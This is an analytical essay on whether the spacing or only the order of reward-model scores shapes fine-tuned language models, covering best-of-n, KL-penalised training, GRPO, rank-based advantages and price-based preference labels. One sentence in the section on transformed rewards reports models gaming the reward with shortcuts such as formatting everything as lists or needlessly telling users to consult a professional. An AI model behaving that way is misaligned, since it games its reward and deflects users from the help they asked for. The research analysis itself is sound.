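The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the developer draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. With n = 4, the best response is chosen unless all four draws miss it, so its probability is 1 − (2/3)⁴ = 0.80. Only the order of the rewards matters, so changing their spacing without changing their order affects neither this probability nor the distance from the starting model. Under the assumptions of *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), that distance, measured as KL divergence,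 is log(n) − (n − 1)/n, or 0.64 for n = 4. Here it is 0.56, because four draws from three responses must include repeats.

When training includes a KL penalty of weight β, the distances between rewards do affect the result. Because the starting probabilities are equal, the best model's probabilities are proportional to exp(r/β). With β = 1, rewards of 1, 3 and 5 give probabilities of 0.016, 0.117 and 0.867. Raising the middle reward to 4 gives 0.013, 0.265 and 0.721, so the middle response becomes more than twice as common.

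A constant added to all the rewards for a prompt cancels, as shown earlier, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. But no choice of β can turn the first set of probabilities into the second. With rewards of 1, 3 and 5, the odds of the best response against the middle one equal the odds of the middle one against the worst at every β, whereas with 1, 4 and 5 they differ at every β. Tuning β can therefore correct for rewards whose overall scale is too large or too small, but not for errors in their relative spacing.

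Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek used for its reasoning models, standardises the rewards first. The language model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and each response receives an advantage:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

As in REINFORCE, training favours responses with positive advantages. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) points out that adding a constant to the rewards or multiplying them by a positive number leaves the advantages unchanged. Stretching the gaps between rewards by different factors changes the advantages. If the group contains each of the three responses once, the middle response has an advantage of 0 when its reward is 3, so the reward term neither encourages nor discourages it. A reward of 4 gives it an advantage of +0.39, so training reinforces it, while a reward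 of 2 gives it −0.39, so training suppresses it.

| Method | Rewards | Worst | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 (probability) | 1, 3, 5 | 0.012 | 0.185 | 0.802 |
| Best of 4 (probability) | 1, 4, 5 | 0.012 | 0.185 | 0.802 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 (probability) | 1, 3, 5 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.867 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 (probability) | 1, 4, 5 | 0.013 | 0.265 | 0.721 |
| GRPO (advantage) | 1, 3, 5 | −1.22 | 0 | +1.22 |
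| GRPO (advantage) | 1, 4, 5 | −1.37 | +0.39 | +0.98 |

The spacing of rewards has no effect on GRPO in two cases. If the reward takes only two values, such as correct and incorrect, there is only one distance between rewards, and standardising removes it. Vojnovic and Yun also show that in a group of two responses, the better one always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, so only their order matters.

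GRPO also standardises the rewards for each prompt separately. If the rewards are 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 for one prompt and 1, 3 and 5 for another, the advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22 for both. The reward model may have learned that the differences between responses matter twenty times as much for the second prompt, but GRPO discards that information before the update. Vojnovic and Yun find that subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation makes the reward part of the objective match that of ordinary RLHF.

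Multiplying rewards and β by the same number leaves the best model unchanged but can affect how quickly training reaches it. For example, rewards of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 with β = 0.05 imply the same best model as rewards of 1, 3 and 5 with β = 1. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that training is slow when rewards vary little across the starting model's responses, no matter how accurately the rewards rank them. This variation depends on both the starting model and the reward model, so the same reward model may train one language model quickly and another slowly.

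### Changing the distances but not the order

In an experiment at Google, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) changed the spacing of the rewards but kept their order. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, they object that Bradley-Terry rewards never show diminishing returns. Suppose one response beats a good reference response 99 percent of the time and another beats it 99.9 percent of the time. A person might barely notice the difference, but the second reward is about 2.3 higher. With a KL weight of 1, training therefore multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by about 10.

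Their remedy replaces the reward r with

u = log S(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reward of a reference response to the same prompt and S is the Bradley-Terry curve. The new reward rises almost in a straight line well below the reference and flattens above it. The factor of 10 becomes 1.01. In the three-response example, with a reference reward of 3, rewards of 1, 3 and 5 become −2.13, −0.69 and −0.13, and the fine-tuned probabilities become 0.079, 0.333 and 0.587. The best response still comes first but no longer dominates.

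Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained reward models on human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, then fine-tuned a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on the rewards with and without the transformation. For helpfulness, the reference was an estimate of the 85th percentile of rewards for the starting model's responses. For harmlessness, it was a refusal such as "I can't answer that". Flatter rewards also change the model less, so the researchers compared runs at similar KL distances from the starting model. Models trained on the transformed rewards won more often at every distance, as judged by both a larger reward model and a larger language model. Fine-tuning on the original rewards also produced more answers that exploited shortcuts, such as formatting everything as a list or telling users to consult a professional.

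Subtracting the reference without applying a nonlinear transformation made no difference, as with any constant shift. Centering the transformation at 0 made results worse. Bradley-Terry training leaves the level of the rewards for each prompt arbitrary, so a reward of 0 can indicate one of the best responses to one prompt and one of the worst to another. Changing the spacing therefore requires first choosing a meaningful zero for each prompt.

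This is good evidence that spacing alone can change the fine-tuned model. It doesn't show that the new spacing matches how people perceive quality, because flattening high rewards also limits the damage when the reward model wrongly gives a response a high score. The judges were also models, so the result depends on how closely their judgments match people's.

The spacing can even affect best-of-n sampling when developers add several rewards together. In an example from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, one response beats the reference 90 percent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Another beats the reference 45 percent of the time on one and 99 percent on the other. Their Bradley-Terry rewards add up to the same total, but after the transformation the balanced response scores higher. A developer who averages separate ratings of helpfulness, correctness and coherence faces the same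 problem, since an order-preserving change to each rating can reverse the order of the averages.

### Fine-tuning on ranks

Developers can also discard the distances between rewards. *InfAlign* (2024) describes a calibrated reward, between 0 and 1, that depends on how a response ranks among the starting model's responses to the same prompt. It stays the same if the original rewards change but their order doesn't. Two responses are far apart on the new scale if many of the starting model's other responses rank between them. The reward model's distances therefore don't need to be right, but a response's rank among typical responses has to be a reasonable measure of its value.

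In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) compute GRPO's advantages from the ranks of the responses in each group. The best response gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. In a group of three, the middle response always gets 0, whether its reward is 3 or 4. They argue that reward models trained on comparisons are good at judging which response is better but unreliable about how much better. Spacing the ranks equally is still an interval assumption, because it treats the gap between first and second place as equal to the gap between fourth and fifth.

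The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for summarisation and chat with eight responses per prompt. GPT-5 compared responses from the rank-based version of GRPO with those from ordinary GRPO after the same number of training steps. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the rank-based version won 52 to 61 percent of comparisons on summarisation and 46 to 59 percent on chat, depending on the stage of training and the sampling temperature. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the final win rates were between 49 and 55 percent. The rank-based version also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. At that point it won 50 to 53 percent of comparisons with the fully trained GRPO model.

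Part of the gain may come from larger updates. GRPO's advantages have an average square of 1. For evenly spaced ranks in a group of G responses, the average square is

4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1))

which is 1.71 for a group of eight. The typical advantage is therefore about 31 percent larger, which also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the larger updates move the model away from its starting point faster. Multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1.31, or comparing the two methods at equal KL distances, would show how much of the improvement comes from using ranks.

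The experiment suggests that a reward model adds little useful information through the distances it assigns between responses to the same prompt, at least when it learned those distances from binary comparisons. The experiment does not test whether distances help prioritize some prompts over others, because neither version can use them for that.

### Why order cannot settle trade-offs between prompts

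The strongest argument for collecting preference strength concerns those priorities. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine two models that differ on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100 units to the developer. Model B has slightly better style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but the developer would much rather have model A.

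From this they derive an impossibility theorem. No algorithm that sees only which response is better for each prompt can pick the most preferred available model for every possible preference and every set of available models. The proof needs only two models and two prompts:

1. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better response to the second.
2. Two developers agree on both comparisons, but one cares more about the first prompt and prefers model 1, while the other cares more about the second and prefers model 2.
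3. Their comparison data are identical, so the algorithm chooses the same model for both.
4. That model is wrong for one of them.

The same reasoning applies to graded comparisons if the labels indicate only order. Suppose model 1 is "much better" on one prompt and model 2 is "slightly better" on two others. Two developers can agree on all three labels and still disagree on whether one strong preference outweighs two weak ones. The three-annotator example also depended on this ratio between the weights of strong and weak preferences. Graded labels do settle some trade-offs that binary labels can't, such as one strong preference against one weak one, if annotators use the labels in the same way for different prompts.

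The proof is sound, but under its standard an algorithm fails if it chooses the wrong model for even one conceivable preference, however unusual. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how often real developers would get the wrong model or how much they would lose. Developers can also use knowledge that isn't in the comparisons. For example, a developer who considers medical errors serious can give medical prompts more weight without asking annotators how strong each preference is.

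A second premise is that no available model gives the best response to every prompt. If one did, the order of the responses would be enough to identify it. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that 27 percent ended with a higher loss than at the start, although the average loss fell. Trade-offs between prompts could explain this, but so could noise or overfitting.

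The KL penalty is a better reason to expect trade-offs. It penalizes every departure from the starting model, so the model should move further where the reward gain is larger. Suppose each of two prompts has two responses that start out equally likely, the penalty weight β is 1, and the rewards differ by 0.2 for the first prompt and 5 for the second. The model that maximizes the penalized reward then chooses the better response 55 percent of the time for the first prompt and 99 percent for the second. A developer who knows only the order of each pair has no basis for treating the two prompts differently.

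The theorem also assumes that comparisons contain no useful noise. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that ordinary binary training already captures preference strength, partly because annotators choose more consistently when differences are larger and partly because the reward model generalises between similar examples. Whitfill and Slocum reply that annotators may be equally consistent about a trivial spelling error and dangerous medical advice. The two groups therefore disagree about whether consistency measures importance well enough, and the theorem does not resolve this.

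### How large the loss can be

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi prove a related result in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* and quantify the loss. They treat a language model as a collection of strategies learned in pretraining, in which fine-tuning only determines which strategy the model uses for each question. They allow unlimited comparisons without noise, but assume there are far more possible questions than the model can tell apart.

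A simplified version of their construction shows how the loss arises. Suppose there are 100 strategies and ten equally large groups of questions, and the model cannot tell the groups apart. A different strategy ranks first for each group. Whatever the algorithm does, at least one of these ten strategies gets a probability of no more than 10 percent. Now suppose that this strategy has a utility of 1 for the group where it ranks first, and that every other strategy has almost none there. For the remaining groups, every strategy has a utility of about 0.01. The comparisons stay the same, because tiny differences are enough to fix the order. Always using the low-probability strategy would give an average utility of 0.109, while the algorithm's choice gives at most 0.019, less than a fifth as much.

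In general, the worst-case ratio grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies, so with many strategies the algorithm can fall far short of the best model. The utilities in the construction are chosen to hurt the algorithm, so the ratio limits what anyone can guarantee but doesn't estimate what happens in practice. The loss disappears if the model can recognise which group a question belongs to.

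Zhao, Dai and Awasthi think that reasoning comes close to the bad case. A model that stops to check its work may solve more problems overall, but the checking looks wasteful whenever the first attempt was right. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they paired a correct answer that included backtracking with a correct answer that did not. Gemini 2.0 Pro, used in place of a human annotator, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of pairs. Such comparisons would teach a model to check less. Preference strength could help if annotators rated the shorter answer only slightly better when both were correct, but rated the careful answer much better when only that answer was correct.

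Binary comparisons can fail to capture the size of utilities even when annotators choose noisily. Suppose annotators choose response A with probability u_A/(u_A + u_B), where u is utility. Utilities of 0.9 and 0.3 then give A 75 percent of the votes, and so do utilities of 0.009 and 0.003. We can estimate the ratio of the two utilities from the votes, but not how much the choice of response matters for that prompt. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi show that under this kind of noise the worst-case loss can grow in proportion to the number of strategies.

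With ordinary Bradley-Terry noise, some guarantees are possible. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and A wins with probability S(b(u_A − u_B)), where b measures how sharply people respond to differences. For a method that trains a model to win head-to-head comparisons against any rival, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) that average utility is at least a fraction

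(2/b) × (1 − exp(−b)) / (1 + exp(−b))

of the best that any model could achieve at the same KL distance. This is 92 percent for b = 1 and 39 percent for b = 5. The guarantee weakens as people's choices become more consistent, because consistent choices reveal less about strength. Standard RLHF has no comparable guarantee when the two responses that annotators compare are not sampled independently.

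A developer may not need strength labels for every pair. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi cite a voting rule that keeps the loss within a constant factor if the comparisons are supplemented with a number of utility values proportional to the squared logarithm of the number of strategies. They also suggest telling annotators to declare a tie unless one response is significantly better, though they expect this to work only where a coarse notion of success is enough. The suggestion resembles Meta's decision to train only on stronger preferences.

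### Asking annotators for a price

Whitfill and Slocum propose using money as a scale with equal steps. They asked annotators for the most they would pay to receive the better response instead of the worse one. That sum replaces the label's numeric code in the squared-error loss for graded comparisons. They prove that, with enough data, this leads to the most preferred model if an extra dollar is always worth the same to the person paying.

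Five annotators priced more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They reported that each pair took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than a simple comparison. For a question about common data structures, the worse response was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and the label was 6.34. In another pair, both responses correctly explained the term "nuclear family", and the label was 0.13. Some labels were values relative to a reference improvement instead of prices, because Whitfill and Slocum tried both methods and included both kinds of label in the dataset.

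Two of their checks on the data are weaker than they seem. The Bradley-Terry model assumes a logistic distribution for the noise in judging a given pair, but assumes nothing about how true differences vary between pairs. The model could therefore hold even though the prices bunch more closely around the middle than a logistic distribution would, which they take as evidence against it. They also found that a model trained on prices predicted held-out prices with 56 percent less squared error than one trained on binary choices. But only the first model was trained to minimize squared error, and rescaling the second model's rewards to fit the prices might have closed part of the gap.

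#### Three experiments

The experiments compare ordinary DPO with a version that fits the reward difference to the price. In the first experiment, the available models were mixtures of two models that differed on only three prompts, so it was practical to ask annotators which model they preferred overall. Training on prices favoured the preferred model in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 percent for ordinary DPO on binary choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7 percent and 33.3 percent respectively.

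This is Whitfill and Slocum's most direct evidence, because people judged the whole models. In 88 percent of cases, order alone led to the same choice as prices. The difference may be somewhat inflated, because an annotator who has just priced three improvements may choose between the models by adding up the prices, and because the researchers picked this design from several pilots after seeing promising results.

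The second experiment replaced human annotators with a reward model and treated its scores as the true rewards. One version of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on the exact differences between scores, and the other trained with DPO on only the signs of those differences. Training on exact differences improved the average true reward by about 50 percent more than DPO did, and it produced a larger improvement after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. The advantage came from pairs with medium and large differences. This result shows how much preference strength could help if annotators reported it perfectly. The test is also unfavourable to binary choices, because the labels always matched the sign of the difference and so contained no noise from which DPO could infer strength.

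The third experiment used the human prices. The table shows how often each trained model favoured the preferred response in held-out pairs, and its win rate on Arena-Hard.

| Measure | DPO | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
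| Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The results fit the theory. Both models favoured the preferred response about equally often, but the one trained on prices did better on important pairs and worse on pairs that differed in style. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged how important each pair was and whether it differed in substance or style.

The absolute scores are a serious weakness. Guessing would favour the preferred response half the time, so neither model learned much about new pairs. The 2.1-point gap on Arena-Hard could easily be due to chance, since the standard error of such a gap with 500 prompts is about 1.4 points. The results also varied greatly with β. At 0.01, training on prices scored 65.0 percent on held-out pairs and DPO scored 50.0 percent, but at 0.25 both scored 34.0 percent, well below guessing. It is encouraging that training on prices matched or beat DPO at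 every value of β, but a measure that moves by 31 points when β changes is an unreliable basis for comparing two methods.

There is also no control that separates the effect of the prices from that of the loss, since the price-based method both adds information about preference strength and replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with squared error. Training with squared error on binary labels would show how much the loss matters by itself. Developers who already collect labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" would learn more from a comparison of prices with those labels, using the same loss for both.

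#### Whether money is a better scale

Annotators do not actually pay the prices they state. Whitfill and Slocum cite findings from experimental economics that hypothetical and real payments do not differ greatly. If each annotator exaggerates every price by the same factor, dividing by that person's standard deviation removes the error. If annotators exaggerate large sums more than small ones, the gaps between high prices become too large relative to the gaps between low ones. Asking for ratings in money was supposed to prevent this uneven spacing.

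Money also doesn't measure the same thing for everyone, since ten dollars means less to a rich annotator than to a poor one. Dividing by the standard deviation corrects for this only if the annotators' true preferences vary by the same amount. Each training pair had just one annotator, but on a small separate set of pairs, annotators' labels agreed about 67 percent of the time.

Another difficulty is that the theorem concerns the developer's preference between models, but hired annotators set the prices. An annotator who doesn't have a particular illness may offer little for correct medical advice about it, even though the advice could be vital to the user who asked. Clearer instructions could help, for example by asking what the improvement would be worth to that user, but the annotator would then be estimating another person's willingness to pay.

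### Preference strength in HelpSteer2's DPO runs

Comparisons with ordinary graded labels are rarer. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on HelpSteer2-Preference with DPO versions of the binary, margin and scaled losses. They evaluated the resulting models on three benchmarks, all of which used language models as judges.

| Model | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
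| Binary DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| DPO with margins | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Scaled DPO | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |

The differences between the three trained models are too small to support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that scaled DPO performs best and that this underlines the value of modelling preference strength. On AlpacaEval, the models' scores lie within 0.7 points of one another, and each has a standard error of about 1.7. On Arena Hard, they lie within 0.3 points, with 95 percent confidence intervals of almost 3 points on either side. Scaled DPO has a slightly larger lead on MT Bench, but the researchers also used that benchmark to choose checkpoints. The KL weight differed as well, at 0.01 for binary DPO and 0.001 for the other two.

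The low KL weight may explain why margins made so little difference. In DPO, the implied reward difference, d, is the KL weight times a change in log-probabilities. With a weight of 0.001, the log-probabilities would have to change by 1,000 to move d by 1, so d probably stayed close to 0. At d = 0, the slopes of the loss for margins of 1, 2 and 3 are 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. The margins therefore acted much like weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.3, which is nearly the same as treating all preferences alike.

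Scaled DPO gave strong preferences up to three times the weight but performed about the same as binary DPO. One possible reason is that the filtering described earlier removed pairs on which annotators disagreed about which response was better. Preference strength matters most when preferences conflict, and the remaining conflicts could arise only where different prompts required conflicting changes to the same model parameters. General benchmarks may also fail to detect a change in which preferences the model prioritizes. On Whitfill and Slocum's held-out pairs, the two methods differed by only half a point until the researchers weighted the pairs by price or importance. Applying the same weighting when evaluating the HelpSteer2 models, with the KL weight held equal, would better test whether graded labels help a model get the important prompts right.
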